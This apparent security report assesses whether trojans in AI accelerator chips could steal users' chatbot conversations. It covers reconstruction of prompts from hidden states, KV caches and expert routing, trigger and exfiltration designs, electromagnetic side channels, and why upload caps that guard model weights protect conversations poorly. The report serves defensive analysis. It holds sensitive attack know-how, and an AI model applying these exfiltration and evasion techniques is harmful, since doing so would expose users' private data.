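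The second attack avoids the problem by running the model forwards. As in SIPIT, the attacker tries candidate tokens and compares the resulting keys with the stolen ones. The attacker only needs to identify which of 128,256 tokens produced a given key, and 1,024 numbers are more than enough for that, even though infinitely many vectors could have produced the same key. The comparison works at any layer, and the attacker needs the cache from only one.

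To save time, Luo and colleagues try the tokens that the model considers most likely first, in batches of 256. They accept a candidate if its distance from the stolen key is more than three standard deviations below the batch average. A wrong token passes this test only 0.13% of the time, but the risk of error grows with each candidate tested. If the right token is the 64th candidate, the attacker finds it about 92% of the time, but finds 20 such tokens in a row only 18% of the time. A mistake also leaves the attacker with the wrong context for every later token. With this simple rule, average similarity ranged from 0.45 to 0.92.

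A threshold calibrated on prompts the attacker already knew raised the scores to between 0.98 and 1.00 at the first, middle and last layers of every model whose exact weights the attacker had. When the attacker had only the public parent of a fine-tuned model, the scores were 0.89 at the first layer, 0.26 in the middle and 0.76 at the last. Using LLaMA-7B's weights to attack its successor, Llama-2-7B, produced text no better than random.

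In the third attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into a copy of the model and adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content." The recovered text had an average similarity of 0.58 to the original, so this attack often gives the gist but seldom the exact words. It needs the cache from every layer, so it is poorly suited to a slow covert channel.

### Text from routing choices alone

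In a mixture-of-experts model, an attacker may not need any of these vectors. Nuriyev and Kulp reconstructed text using only the record of which experts handled each token. They ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, cut into 32-token passages, and trained a second model to predict the text from these records. It correctly predicted 91.2% of tokens in passages that weren't used in training. A simpler decoder that processed each token separately got 63.1% right, so much of the accuracy came from using neighbouring tokens.

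The trace can hold up to 206 bits per token, and 17.6 bits are enough to identify a token. A single layer's 15.1 bits would be too few to give each token in the vocabulary its own pattern.

Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder used the routing at all 24 layers, and they haven't measured its accuracy with fewer. A chip that runs all 24 layers would normally receive the token numbers too, so a trojan there wouldn't need the routing data. A mid-pipeline chip has routing data only for its own layers. A chip that holds only some of the experts has even less. With 4 of the 32 experts, it would process about 43% of the tokens at a given layer if the model used all combinations of experts equally often.

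Nuriyev and Kulp also haven't determined how accuracy changes for passages of hundreds or thousands of tokens, or tested whether a decoder trained on one model works on another. Their result is probably more useful to someone outside the chip. If each expert has its own GPU, an observer who could see which GPUs were busy might reconstruct the trace without reading the data.

### Do rounding, noise or depth protect users?

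Rounding a model's weights does very little to protect prompts. Providers often store weights in 8 or even 4 bits to save memory. The theorem doesn't formally cover this, because rounding isn't a smooth operation, but SIPIT recovered all 50 test prompts from each of two models with 4-bit weights. Dong and colleagues also found that 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama-3 were about as easy to invert as the original.

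Enough noise can stop an attack, but it also damages the model. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SIPIT still succeeds if the error in each hidden state is less than half the smallest distance between the states that two different tokens would produce. When Dong and colleagues added noise to the input embeddings, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell below 40% while the translation attack still worked almost as well as before. Noise strong enough to stop the attack left the model guessing at random.

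Luo and colleagues found the same trade-off with the KV cache. The matching attack kept much of its success on the other models they report results for, even with noise that cut Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 67% to 28%. With one type of noise, Dong and colleagues' optimization attack failed at every level they tried, but their translation model still worked at mild levels. Fan and colleagues got better protection, with only a small loss of performance, by adding noise in the directions that most confuse an attacker.

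But none of this happens by default. A provider would have to add the noise before the data reached the compromised chip, and the layers on that chip would still have to produce good answers from the noisy data.

Some attacks recover less text from deeper layers. On a 32-layer Llama-2 model, Dong and colleagues recovered 53% of short prompts exactly from layer 2, 32% from layer 16 and 4% from layer 32. The information is still present in the deeper layers, but it is harder for their search to recover. In the models Nikolaou and colleagues tested, the smallest distances between prompts' states generally grew with depth, and SIPIT took only slightly longer at the last layer than at the first. Luo and colleagues' calibrated attack was also nearly perfect at the last layer. Providers therefore can't rely on users' text staying private just because a chip handles later layers.

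### What a spy would choose

Token numbers are much the better target wherever the chip has them.

| Data | What the spy needs to read it | Best reported recovery | Size relative to a token number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | The tokenizer's table | Exact | 1 |
| Routing trace, all layers | 100 million tokens of matched text and traces | 91% of tokens in 32-token passages (Nuriyev and Kulp) | 12–21 |
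| Keys from one layer of the KV cache (Llama-3.1-8B) | Weights of the model or a close relative | Nearly perfect with the exact weights (Luo and colleagues) | about 1,000 |
| Hidden states at one layer (LLaMA-3.2-1B) | Weights, or matched pairs of text and states | Exact for short prompts (Nikolaou and colleagues); F1 of 87 for a 4,112-token prompt (Dong and colleagues) | 1,900 |

If the trojan is in the chip's design, every copy has it, and a spy may have an easier option than inverting activations. When a provider splits a model over eight pipeline stages, one group of chips in eight is at the first stage and receives the token numbers, so the spy could read those and ignore the other seven groups. A spy who had swapped a few chips during packaging, and couldn't control where they ended up, would have more reason to invert activations.

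Training data is also easier to get for an open-weight model, because the spy can download the weights and generate any amount of it. For a proprietary model, the spy would have to steal the weights too or collect matched pairs of prompts and activations, for example by sending known prompts to the service and capturing the activations they produce. Those pairs would have to come out through the same covert channel. At one kilobit a second, sending routing traces for 100 million tokens would take eight to fourteen months, assuming the spy's own prompts kept reaching the compromised chip. A new version of the model could make the data useless before the collection was complete.

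The chip at the last stage of a pipeline produces the answer, so a trojan there could send out the answer's exact token numbers using little bandwidth, and the spy could try to guess the prompt from them. In tests by Ye, Hu and colleagues (*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, 2025), one of the earlier methods, Output2prompt, recovered just 4% of user prompts exactly from the replies. The spy would learn what the model told the lawyer about the risky clauses, but would have to send out the far larger hidden states to get the contract itself.

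## What have experiments shown about hardware that leaks user data?

Inversion only helps a spy who already has the activations. First, a trojan has to find the user's data among everything else moving through the chip and send out a copy that someone can turn back into words. Researchers have worked on all of these steps, but usually one at a time and on small systems that classify images. They rarely manufacture a chip. Some simulate the circuit in software, and others use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits its owner can rewire after buying it, so they can plant a trojan just by changing a design file.

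### Finding user data inside the chip

In *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (2019), Zhao, Hu and colleagues described a circuit that finds the user's input in an accelerator's memory traffic. The input is a small part of that traffic, since most of what an accelerator reads from memory is weights and intermediate results. The trojan sits in the memory controller, which handles all data passing between the accelerator and its main memory. The researchers assume that the attacker supplied the controller and knows nothing about the model that will run on the chip.

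In a simulation of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, the input image made up 1.23% of memory traffic. The trojan finds the image without examining all the other data by monitoring the pattern of reads and writes, which differs between layer types. When the pattern indicates that the network has finished its last layer, the chip's next read must be a new image.

The trojan then checks that image for a special geometric pattern. If it finds one, it wipes some of the network's intermediate results to make the answer wrong. It recognised every trigger image in the tests, even after blurring, cropping, scaling or a slight rotation. On 1.28 million ordinary photographs, its false alarm rate was 0.02% or 0.2% (the paper gives both figures), and a version with twice as much checking hardware raised no false alarms. The circuit would take up 0.088% of the memory controller's area. A longer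 version of the work, *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), puts it at 0.00024% of the whole accelerator and adds an attack that makes the network give an answer the attacker chooses.

This trojan doesn't send any data out. A spy would need only the part that finds the input, and that part relies on features of image networks that language models don't share. Image networks of that period started with one kind of layer and ended with another, and the trojan uses the change as a landmark. A language model repeats nearly the same block dozens of times.

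The user's data is also a far smaller share of the traffic. When LLaMA-3.2-1B generates one token for one user, the chip reads about a gigabyte of weights, assuming one byte per weight, while the token's ID takes 17 bits, roughly one part in half a billion. Serving many users at once raises that share, because the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, but it also mixes the users' tokens together.

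On the other hand, a trojan may not have to search all that traffic, because token numbers enter the chip by a known route. But the serving software decides where they go next, and its developers update it often, while nobody can update a circuit in the same way after manufacture.

A trojan would also benefit from selecting which conversations to send, because at one kilobit a second it could send only about one request in 880, and most of a random sample would not interest a spy. Judging what a conversation is about seems to take far more circuitry than anyone could hide. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for that circuitry by using the model itself for recognition.

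The attacker alters a few of the model's weights so that one to three neurons (units that each produce one activation) give unusually high values whenever a picture contains a small square patch. The trojan monitors only those neurons, and when all of them pass a threshold, it changes the network's final scores so that the network gives the attacker's chosen label. Without the trojan, the altered model still classifies the patched pictures correctly, so someone who tests it on trojan-free hardware finds nothing wrong.

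With the trojan, the one-neuron version worked every time on four image datasets, and the three-neuron version worked 93% to 100% of the time. Without the trojan, the patch produced the attacker's label in at most 0.6% of cases. The altered models lost less than three percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures. The extra circuits took up at most 0.1% of the chip's area. They added up to 3.4% to the power use of one very compact accelerator and under 0.05% to that of the others. The area and power figures are estimates from chip-design software for an old manufacturing process, and nobody made the chips.

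Amgain and colleagues use the signal for sabotage. A spy could in principle use a similar signal to decide when to start copying, and they say that their split between model and hardware could serve other aims, though they leave open how stealthy or cheap that would be. But several things would make it harder in a data centre:

- Their attacker controls the model as well as the chip, because the customer hands the model to the hardware maker for installation. A company that buys GPUs loads its own weights, and it may change models several times while it owns the chip.
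- They tried watching single neurons in a model with a conventional backdoor (one trained in with doctored examples), and no neuron clearly separated the patched pictures from the ordinary ones. A trojan that had to work with an unaltered model might therefore have to watch many activations, which takes more circuitry.
- Their trigger is a square of three pixels by three that looks the same every time. A lawyer can word a contract in countless ways.

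Amgain and colleagues also leave GPUs out of their threat model, which covers specialised chips for small devices.

Other researchers have designed a trigger for an attacker who runs only some of a network's layers and may never see the input. The trigger uses statistics of those layers' outputs. A trojan in the middle of a pipeline would be in a similar position, but the networks studied were again image classifiers.

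Research on trojans in accelerators is still mostly about sabotage. *FINN-Tro* (2026), published in September, describes six trojan configurations that ran on a real FPGA board and went undetected throughout the automated design process. All six make the network less accurate, but none leaks data. They activate by counting, regardless of the input, and the paper leaves triggers that respond to the input for future work.

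### Getting a copy out

The simplest leak is an extra path from the chip's memory to its output. In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues added several trojans to the design of a circuit that recognises handwritten digits. Most feed the circuit wrong data, and the most damaging one cut its accuracy from 99.64% to 6.32%. Another attaches the network's weights and biases (constants added to each sum) to the output signals without changing the calculation, so the circuit's accuracy on 5,000 test images was still 99.64% with that trojan active.

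On average, these trojans increased the circuit's area by 0.4% and its power use by 0.33%, and didn't slow it down. Chen and colleagues fed random images to the design for seven days without triggering a trojan. But formal verification, which checks the design mathematically, exposed each one in about 0.3 seconds.

A week of testing wasn't enough because the trojan activates only after a rare sequence of inputs followed by a delay. It then acts on every later input. A spy could use the same design to keep a trojan off while the buyer tested the chip, then turn it on permanently with a single unusual request.

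Chen and colleagues widened the output to fit the stolen data, which an engineer who knew the intended design might notice. They suggested that a simple encoding would make the extra width unnecessary. *Empirical study on security verification and assessment of neural network accelerator* (2023) describes six trojans, some of which hide leaked data in the normal output. The overhead was less than 1.5%, and the leaks caused no functional errors.

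A path like this could presumably carry a user's input as easily as a weight, since it copies whatever its designer connects it to. But these leaks only reach the circuit's output. In a data centre, that output goes only to the server's processor, so a spy would still need a way to collect the leaked data.

An attacker can also leak a network's answers without adding a circuit to the accelerator. In one set of experiments, researchers trained small image and speech networks to give the right answer while drawing a distinctly different pattern of power for each answer. They ran the networks on two FPGA boards, with voltage sensors elsewhere on the same chip, and trained a second program to guess the answer from the sensor readings. For one digit-recognition network, the share of correct guesses rose from 56% with normal training to 89% with the modified training. For a network that sorts photographs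 into ten classes, the share rose from 42% to 75%.

Both gains are 33 percentage points, the largest in the experiments. The altered networks usually lost about two points of accuracy, and at most four. The leak survived heating the chip to 40 °C and cooling it to 0 °C, and another 100 rounds of ordinary training barely weakened it. An inspector looking for extra circuits in the accelerator would find none, because the change is in the weights.

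Spying on a chatbot would be much harder than these experiments. In them, the attacker has to supply the model and know when each calculation starts and stops. The best results come from repeating each calculation ten times and averaging the readings, but a new message normally goes through a chatbot once. Picking one of ten answers also reveals at most 3.3 bits, while a language model picks from 100,000 or more tokens at every step.

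A spy would also find it harder to put sensors in a GPU than in an FPGA. Cloud companies can rent parts of one FPGA to different customers, and a hostile customer can build sensors in its own part, but customers can't add circuits to a GPU. Someone who could plant a sensor in a GPU during manufacture could probably connect a trojan directly to the data, which would work much better.

In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) sent stolen data wirelessly across a room. Their trojan targets small devices that have both an AI accelerator and a Wi-Fi radio. It reads the model's weights from memory and hides one byte in each frame (a short burst of data) that the device transmits in normal use. A second radio within Wi-Fi range, typically 30 to 50 metres indoors, picks up the frames and reassembles the weights. The device's intended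 receiver made no more errors than usual.

This trojan has no trigger and sends the weights continuously, over and over. It increased the logic in the radio's control circuits by about 1%, from 35,751 units to 36,104. Barbaza and colleagues calculate that it leaks 3,105 bytes a second when the device is sending full-sized frames at a high speed. At that rate, leaking the largest of their models, a 22-megabyte image classifier, takes just under two hours.

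The test board was too small to hold an accelerator, so the team supplied the weights from outside. The experiment therefore tested the radio part of the trojan but not its connection to a working AI chip. Barbaza and colleagues argue that this makes no difference because the trojan only has to read memory. Their argument is reasonable for weights but less clear for conversations, which pass through only once.

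The channel's speed would also suit conversations better than model weights. At about 25 kilobits a second, the channel would take ten years to send a terabyte of weights, but it could send about 19,500 average requests a day as token numbers. That is just under 3% of the text passing through one chip, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 50,000 tokens a second.

Text also tolerates a poor signal better than model weights do. At the weakest signal that Barbaza and colleagues consider good enough for fast Wi-Fi, about 7 bits in every 10,000 arrived wrong. These errors ruined all but one of the stolen models, because a single wrong bit can turn a small weight into an enormous one. To repair the largest models, the spy had to receive the weights nine times and take a majority vote on each bit.

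At 17.6 bits per token, the same error rate would corrupt 1.2% of tokens, or about 77 in an average request. Each error would put an unrelated word fragment into the text, which a reader could usually notice and often correct by guessing the original.

The trojan would have to keep a copy of a conversation to resend it nine times. Even sending it once takes some storage, because an average request is about 14 kilobytes as token numbers and would take more than four seconds to transmit at this rate. The trojans in these experiments store almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues put the typical memory on an accelerator at 100 to 300 kilobytes, so an extra 14 kilobytes would have been conspicuous there, but it would be tiny next to the memory on a data-centre GPU.

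The main obstacle is that data-centre accelerators don't normally have Wi-Fi radios. Barbaza and colleagues say their method would also work with Bluetooth and ZigBee, but those also use radio. The experiment is good evidence that a small circuit can hide data in traffic that a device was already going to send, but it doesn't establish that a GPU could hide data in a server's traffic.

### Recovering words from physical signals

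Experiments on side channels, which leak data by accident, give some idea of how much text a spy could recover from a weak signal that a trojan sent on purpose.

In October 2026, Alhalawani and colleagues reported the first recovery of a language model's output from electromagnetic emissions alone. They ran LLaMA-3.2-1B without a GPU, on the main processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card. They held a small magnetic probe against the circuit board at the processor and recorded the processor's emissions with an oscilloscope. The recording of a single token shows the model's 16 layers one after another, followed by the step that the attack uses, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary.

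The researchers began with 50 words connected with health and privacy, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression". They recorded the model producing each word 2,415 times, for a total of 120,750 recordings, and trained a program to tell the words apart. It was right on 97.2% of the recordings kept out of training. The program worked from spectrograms, which show how a signal's frequencies change over time. Programs that worked from the raw signal scored between 5% and 7%, compared with 2% for guessing.

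An attacker could use fewer recordings. Accuracy was 66% with 100 recordings per word and 89% with 250. But the attacker would have to record every word of interest that many times on a similar device.

Three features of the set-up made the job easier than it would be outside a laboratory:

- The processor ran at a fixed 1,500 megahertz. Processors normally change speed with their workload, which stretches and compresses the signal.
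- The computer sent out an electrical pulse to mark the step under study, so the recordings lined up exactly. Alhalawani and colleagues don't assume that a real attacker would have this pulse, and they suggest that software could line up the recordings by matching patterns, but they didn't test that.
- The main set of recordings used one fixed request, to say "hello" and then the word, so the word was always the second token of the answer.

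The training and test recordings also came from the same collection. Alhalawani and colleagues acknowledge that signals would vary between sessions and suggest training on recordings from several sessions.

A spy doesn't know in advance which words will come up, so the team also tried to identify tokens from the full vocabulary of 128,256. A program estimated the 2,048 numbers of the model's final hidden state from each recording, then used the model's published weights to convert that estimate into a score for every token. The right token scored highest 94.3% of the time for words in the training set, but the method didn't work at all with 250 or fewer recordings per word.

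It did much worse on 25 words that weren't in the training set. In the best version, the right token had a median rank of 54 and was among the top 100 in 67% of recordings, but never among the top five. In an earlier version, the guesses for "clinic" included "doctor" and "patient". An eavesdropper would learn the general subject but not the word itself. The 50-word program also revealed the subject, because it assigned higher confidence to unfamiliar medical words than to other unfamiliar words.

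A rank of 54 still helps a spy, because picking one token from the whole vocabulary takes 17 bits, while picking one from a list of 100 takes fewer than 7. The surrounding text could supply many of the missing bits, since a good language model can reconstruct ordinary text from only 2 or 3 bits per token. Alhalawani and colleagues didn't combine the ranking with a language model, and it is uncertain how well that would work, since errors in one word would make the next harder to guess.

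Their last experiment tried to recover the prompt. They trained an inversion model on 2.55 million pairs of prompts and hidden states generated in software, then gave it hidden states estimated from the emissions. In 1,024 tests, the reconstructed prompt contained the right keyword 88.7% of the time, and its average similarity in meaning to the original was 0.82. When the user's word was "pregnancy", the model reconstructed a request to echo the phrase "hello pregnancy", but when it was "sadness", the model reconstructed a request for "hello sleep".

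This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the prompts all had the same form and differed only in one word, which the model was about to say. The team's measurements indicate that the final hidden state depends more on the next word than on how the request is phrased. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, in theory, this hidden state identifies the entire prompt, but the hidden states of similar prompts can differ very little. An estimate of the hidden state that is too rough to identify an unfamiliar word is therefore unlikely to be precise enough to recover the clauses of a contract.

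A data-centre GPU would be a much harder target than a Raspberry Pi. The Raspberry Pi had only one user, and the last step took 22.5 milliseconds for one token. In NVIDIA's DeepSeek-R1 test, a GB300 chip produced a token every 0.14 milliseconds on average while serving many users at once, so the users' signals would overlap. Alhalawani and colleagues also expect GPUs to be harder targets.

GPUs can also leak data through their emissions. Alhalawani and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers used emissions to extract model weights from an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small board with a GPU, and later from tensor cores, the specialised matrix units in many NVIDIA chips. Weights are easier to extract this way than user data because an attacker can combine many recordings of the same weights.

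### Side channels inside a shared machine

A hostile program on the same machine can exploit some side channels without a physical probe. When a model looks up a token's embedding, the processor fetches the token's row of the embedding table into its cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. Another program can time its own memory accesses to work out which row was fetched, and therefore which token was used. Alhalawani and colleagues describe two such attacks from 2025, one of which recovered up to 40% of English text. Both target models that run on a computer's main processor.

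*MoEcho* (2025) targets mixture-of-experts models, in which the choice of experts leaves traces in caches, memory management and performance counters. The attacks work on both ordinary processors and GPUs, and the researchers used the traces to infer prompts and reconstruct answers. *GATEBLEED* (2025) targets the matrix unit in recent Intel server processors. The unit partly powers down when idle and takes time to power back up, so the timing of a calculation reveals whether the unit was used recently. The researchers used this timing to tell which expert a model had chosen.

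Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder recovered text from expert choices, but it had a complete, error-free record of those choices. A program that monitors the chip from outside gets a noisier record, and when the chip processes a batch, the program also has to determine which choices belong to which user.

These attacks exploit ordinary performance features, so they need no trojan. They matter partly because a chip designer could make such a leak worse without adding anything that looks like a spying circuit. For example, a power-saving feature deliberately made to wake slightly too slowly is hard to distinguish from a design compromise. The spy would then need a program running on the same machine. A large AI company that doesn't share its servers could prevent this more easily than a company that rents space on shared ones.

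### Which steps no one has combined

The table lists what came out of each device, and whether the researchers planted the leak or found one that was already there.

| Study | What leaked | Device | Planted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues; Hu and colleagues | Nothing (wrong answers) | Simulated image accelerator | Yes, in the memory controller |
| Amgain and colleagues | Nothing (wrong answers) | Circuit designs for image accelerators | Yes, in the chip and the weights |
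| *FINN-Tro* | Nothing (wrong answers) | FPGA board | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Weights and biases | Simulated digit-recognition circuit | Yes |
| *Empirical study on security verification and assessment of neural network accelerator* | Confidential data, hidden in outputs | Neural-network accelerator design | Yes |
| Power-use experiments | The network's answer, from 8 to 11 options | Two FPGA boards with sensors on the chip | Yes, in the weights |
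| Barbaza and colleagues | Weights | Radio board without an accelerator | Yes |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Output words and the gist of short prompts | Raspberry Pi 5 | No |
| *MoEcho* | Expert choices, and text inferred from them | Processors and GPUs | No |
| *GATEBLEED* | Expert choices | Intel server processor | No |

In these experiments, the planted leaks carried weights or simple labels, and the attacks that recovered a language model's text used accidental leaks. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a trojan in a data-centre accelerator running a large model can find one user's tokens among many, let alone send them out of the building to be read at the other end.

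Some of the steps are more doubtful than others. If the trojan sends token numbers, an attacker needs only a published table to turn them into text. Copying data to a chip's output takes very little circuitry, at least in small designs. Finding the tokens in a GPU whose software keeps changing is more speculative. Sending them out may also be harder, since the only planted leak described here that crossed a room used a radio, which GPUs lack.

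The evidence is also limited by what university researchers can build. They can quickly add a trojan to an FPGA, but they don't have the design files for an NVIDIA GPU and can't manufacture an altered one. A chip company or a state might be able to run the full experiment, but would have good reasons to keep the result secret.

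## Would limits on outgoing traffic stop it, and whose data would be taken?

An AI provider can limit how much data leaves its data centre, and the limit applies to anyone who uses the data centre's network, including a thief who controls the hardware inside. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Researchers proposed such limits to protect model weights, but the limits do much less to protect conversations.

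### Why a cap makes weights hard to steal

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that limiting outgoing traffic makes weights harder to steal, because weights are very large files and a chatbot's replies are short. If a provider caps traffic at roughly what its customers need, a thief has to send the weights through whatever capacity is left. Greenblatt contrasted weights with the smaller things defenders more often have to protect, such as dissidents' emails and source code, both of which people now paste into chatbots.

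The cap works best when the weights are large compared with all the replies that have to leave. Greenblatt expected the two to be roughly similar in size for a company's best model, because if customers generated vastly more text than the model was trained on, the company would have done better to spend more on training. Also, most of the tokens a model handles are in prompts, which don't have to be sent back out.

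Models on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied wrote 2.5 trillion tokens in a year. That is about 10 terabytes of plain text, ten times the size of a one-terabyte model. But a provider can compress replies before they cross the boundary and expand them on the other side. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, language models adapted to particular topics compressed real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of the size they take up when stored as token numbers. At that rate, the year of replies would take up 0.55 terabytes. If the provider capped outgoing traffic at that amount, a thief couldn't get a one-terabyte model out within the year, even by using the entire allowance.

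The largest companies have less margin. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026), a blog post about the same research, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. A thief who took over all the outgoing traffic would have the weights in a day, or in ten days if the company compressed its replies tenfold and lowered the cap to match. But as a commenter on the post pointed out, customers would get no replies during that time, and someone would notice. In practice, the thief can use only the spare capacity that the provider leaves for busy periods, and only as much of it as would go unnoticed.

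Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* announced preliminary controls on outgoing traffic in May 2025. The company's security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual, and Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits low enough that stealing model weights undetected would be very difficult. It designed these protections mainly against non-state attackers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* to defend against the most capable states, and it calls for hardware that enforces the limit even if nobody detects the theft.

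Greenblatt gave only about a 25% chance that caps on outgoing traffic could cheaply rule out theft of the weights by anyone who didn't get past the data centre's physical security. According to a later comment under the post, the idea had become somewhat less compelling because companies had begun to serve smaller models.

### Why it does less for conversations

The cap in the SL5 draft explicitly assumes that the protected model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues say that where this isn't true, the organisation needs other controls. User text can't meet the condition, because a copy of a reply is the same size as the reply.

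Prompts are a partial exception, because they come in and don't have to go out. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, a trojan that copied everything would send about fifteen times as many tokens as the replies contain. A tight cap on outgoing traffic would block most of those tokens, but the spy can do without most of them.

Suppose the platform capped its outgoing traffic at just 1% above the average, which is tighter than a real service could manage because demand varies during the day. Its replies come to about 27 gigabytes a day as plain text, so the cap would leave 270 megabytes of spare capacity. A thief would need ten years to send out a terabyte of weights at that rate, but a spy could send out about 20,000 average-sized requests a day as token numbers. If the platform also compressed its replies to a tenth of their size as token numbers and lowered the cap to match,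 the spare capacity would shrink to 15 megabytes a day. Sending out the weights would then take 180 years, but the spy could still send out 1,100 requests a day.

A limit on outgoing data that is strict enough to protect a model's weights can therefore still let an attacker steal a lot of text. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) proposed using a language model to flag outgoing data that doesn't look like ordinary text. Karvonen saw no problem with 100 megabytes of flagged data a day, because stealing two terabytes of weights at that rate would take 20,000 days. But 100 megabytes could hold the token numbers of about 7,200 average requests.

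The risk of being caught also affects the two kinds of theft differently. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled a thief who smuggles weights out over the network and fails if the defender notices before the last piece has left. If the chance of detection is p each day and the theft takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^T.

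They set p at 0.1% and assumed that the thief controls up to 200,000 customer accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day. They also assumed that the thief can use up to a tenth of that text's bits. At those limits, a model with 1.8 trillion parameters takes 6,000 days to steal, and the thief has a 0.25% chance of finishing. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size, then repairing the damage with further training, cuts the time to 188 days and raises the chance to 83%. A trojan could hardly compress the weights this way by itself, because the method involves sorting them into groups of similar values.

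A spy who collects conversations keeps everything that got out before the discovery. If n requests leave each day, the expected total is about

n / p.

At one kilobit a second, the spy could send out 780 average requests a day. With the same 0.1% daily risk, the spy could expect to get about 780,000 requests over nearly three years. If the daily risk were ten times higher, the spy could still expect 78,000, while the thief would have practically no chance of getting the uncompressed model out.

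Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the possibility that an attacker who sends more data is easier to detect. Including it would probably favor the spy over the thief, because the spy can send less and stay hidden longer, while a thief who slows down needs more days to finish. But a spy who was discovered would lose more than one channel, because buyers everywhere would start examining chips of the same type.

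In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that the techniques AI companies use to build their models have the same problem as user text. Some of the most valuable ideas lack a natural "size defense" because they are small enough to leak in a phone call.

### Which conversations would get out?

A trojan with a slow channel can send out only a small fraction of the data it receives, and it has little information for selecting that fraction. It receives a mixture of many users' requests without the users' names, while other chips handle the rest of each user's conversations and sometimes part of the same request. The estimates below assume that the trojan has access to the token IDs.

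The spy could let the trojan sample requests at random, build it to select them by content, or try to get it into machines that only the target uses. For example, if all 1,000 employees of an organisation used the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, they would make up about one in 315 of its users. In this example, one chip carries a trojan. By Epoch AI's estimate, the chip handles about 690,000 requests a day, and the trojan can send out 780 of them.

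With random sampling, two or three of the 780 would come from the organisation, assuming its employees use the service as much as other users do. The spy would wait more than a year, on average, for one request from any particular employee. The requests would come from unrelated conversations, and often nothing would show who wrote them. Random sampling might suit a spy who wants to know what a whole population is asking about, but it would be a poor way to follow one ministry.

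An attacker could collect more data by compromising more chips. If each chip independently took one request in 880, even chips that process the same tokens would seldom pick the same request, so a hundred chips would collect nearly a hundred times as much as one. Inspectors would also have more chances to find a trojan. Random sampling needs less circuitry than selecting requests by content, but a trojan that samples randomly sends data whenever the chip is busy, so an inspector could catch it with any test prompt.

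Selecting requests by content could raise the yield considerably, depending on how often the trojan picks the wrong ones. Suppose it looks for signs of the organisation, such as its name, and recognises only one in ten of the organisation's requests, because most people don't mention their employer when they ask a chatbot something. It then finds about 220 a day. If it also wrongly picks 0.1% of everyone else's requests, it has another 690 a day to send. The total is slightly more than the channel can carry, so about 190 of the organisation's requests get out. If it wrongly picks 1%, other people's requests take up most of the channel, and only 24 of the organisation's get out.

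A small circuit probably could not be that accurate with language. Zhao and colleagues' trojan rarely raised a false alarm, but it only had to recognise a geometric pattern. A name can become different tokens depending on the model, the spelling and the language, and journalists or job applicants may mention the organisation too. The spy's interests will also change while the chip is in service. A commenter on Greenblatt's post warns that attackers could send coded messages to compromised hardware through the service's ordinary customer interface, which might let a spy update the list. But a trojan that accepts new instructions needs even more circuitry, and someone else might find out how to use it.

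A selective trojan is harder to catch in a laboratory, because one with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would respond to only a handful of prompts out of a few thousand ordinary ones. If investigators did find it, they might be able to read its list of names and learn whom the spy was after, and perhaps who the spy was.

If the organisation has dedicated hardware, the trojan doesn't need to select its requests. All 780 come from its staff, over 300 times as many as with random sampling on a shared chip, and the spy knows whose they are. Users on the platform averaged about 53 requests a day each, many of them presumably through automated tools. At that rate the organisation would make 53,000 requests a day, and a single trojan could send out about 1.5% of them. If the organisation made fewer requests, the trojan could send out a larger share.

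The spy still has to get a trojan into those particular machines. One way is to swap chips in the organisation's order, which leaves few altered chips for anyone to find by accident. At the highest of the five security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define, a company buys equipment for its most sensitive projects through separate channels, to defend against states that have compromised some suppliers but not all. This would make a swap harder, but it wouldn't stop a trojan in the chip's design, because every channel would deliver the same chip. An organisation that pays for its own machines is also more likely to inspect them, and may keep them off the internet.

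### Someone has to receive the data

All of these yields assume that the data can reach the spy after it leaves the chip. If it can't, the yield is zero, however little data each conversation takes. This is probably the best argument against the scheme, and it is strongest for isolated networks.

The network described in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues has no outside connections. Its rooms have shielding to keep radio signals in and dedicated power conditioning to stop anyone working out what the machines are doing from the power line. The racks that run protected models have their own shielding. Staff can't bring in wireless devices, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Traffic from those racks that leaves the secure area travels in hardened conduits or lines with alarms, even if it is encrypted. A spy would need an accomplice or a second device inside,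 and would then have to get the data out of the building.

Unlike a cap on outgoing traffic, isolation protects a one-page memo as well as it protects a terabyte of model weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. The design is meant to protect the data users send and receive as well as the model.

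Specialists disagree about how much of this is worth paying for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and found that some with backgrounds in conventional cybersecurity doubted the value of shielded facilities and similar measures. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered these measures essential against states. The intelligence experts may know of attacks that the others don't, or they may be used to larger budgets.

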